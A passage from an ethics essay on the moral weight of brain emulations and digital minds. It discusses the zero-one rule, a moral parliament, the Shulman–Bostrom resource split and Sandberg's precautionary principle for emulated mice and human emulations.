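One alternative is the *zero-one rule*, which rescales each moral view so that the worst possible outcome scores 0 and the best scores 1. Suppose the worst outcome is that the woman and all ten emulations stay in pain, and the best is that the doctor relieves everyone. On the equal view, treating the emulations scores 10/11 and treating the woman scores 1/11. On the unequal view, the ten emulations together count for a tenth as much as she does, so treating them scores 1/11 and treating her scores 10/11. If the doctor finds the views equally likely, each option averages one half. The rule favours treating the emulations if there are more than ten of them and the woman if there are fewer.

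Tomasik doesn't think we should apply this rule everywhere. Under it, a person unsure whether to care about all animals or only about themselves would probably have to be selfish, because bringing one life close to its best possible state is much easier than doing so for every animal on Earth. He prefers to imagine a *moral parliament*, in which each view has a faction and the factions bargain over resources. A charity whose founder was torn between the equal and unequal views might spend half its budget on emulations and half on biological people, without deciding how many emulations equal one person.

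Bargaining can work well if the two sides want different things. Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies for a future with super-beneficiaries: giving humans all the resources, giving super-beneficiaries all of them, or giving humans 0.01% and super-beneficiaries the rest. Someone who wants to maximise total well-being would find the split about 99.99% as good as giving everything to super-beneficiaries. Shulman and Bostrom think ordinary humans might find the split at least 90% as good as keeping everything, because digital minds would make the world so rich that 0.01% of its resources would far exceed what humanity has now.

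The compromise is attractive, but it assumes that the digital minds can benefit. If consciousness needs biology that they lack, 99.99% of the world's resources would go to minds that feel nothing. People who take that possibility seriously should probably bargain for a larger human share, or for delay while researchers look for better evidence.

### Sandberg's precautionary principle

Researchers who build emulations need a rule for the first emulated mouse long before anyone divides up the world's resources. Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, proposed one in a 2014 article on the ethics of brain emulation. BioEdge's *Great suffering software!* quotes his advice to presume that an emulation may have any mental properties the original has, and to treat it accordingly. Under this rule, an emulated mouse would get the same protection as a laboratory mouse. According to *Can software suffer?*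 (2014), a summary of the article, Sandberg concludes that modellers urgently need to safeguard against suffering in software.

This means acting as though $p$ and $s$ were both zero, which is easy to justify when precautions require little sacrifice. If researchers could block an emulated mouse's pain signals by changing a line of code, without spoiling the experiment, they should do so even if they thought there was only a 1% chance that the mouse felt anything.

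Precautions can also be very expensive. Sandberg describes a case in which researchers make human emulations that turn out to be badly ill. If it would be wrong to end life support for a human patient in the same condition, it would be wrong to shut down the emulation. Researchers might end up supporting many emulated patients who needed a lot of computing power, contributed nothing to the research and had no realistic chance of a cure. At $20,000 an hour, each would use money that could help thousands of people who certainly feel pain.

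Treating an emulation according to its mental properties doesn't always mean treating it like a human patient, though. Sandberg told Live Science that death is usually bad partly because it ends experience and identity irreversibly. An emulation that is destroyed and then restored from a backup loses only its memories since the backup. Researchers could therefore pause a sick emulation and store it cheaply until there was a cure. This would avoid most of the harm, but if no cure ever came, the pause would be hard to distinguish from death.

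False attributions could also harm animals. Suppose a laboratory can do a painful test on a real mouse or on an emulated one. A committee that gives both the same weight has no reason to prefer the emulation. But if the emulated mouse has 0.63 times the expected weight of a real one, using it does less expected harm, and equal treatment could mean hurting a real mouse unnecessarily. A committee that gave emulations no weight, however, might let the laboratory run the test on 100 copies, since copies are easy to make once the emulation exists. If each copy counts separately, the expected harm would equal that of hurting 63 real mice.
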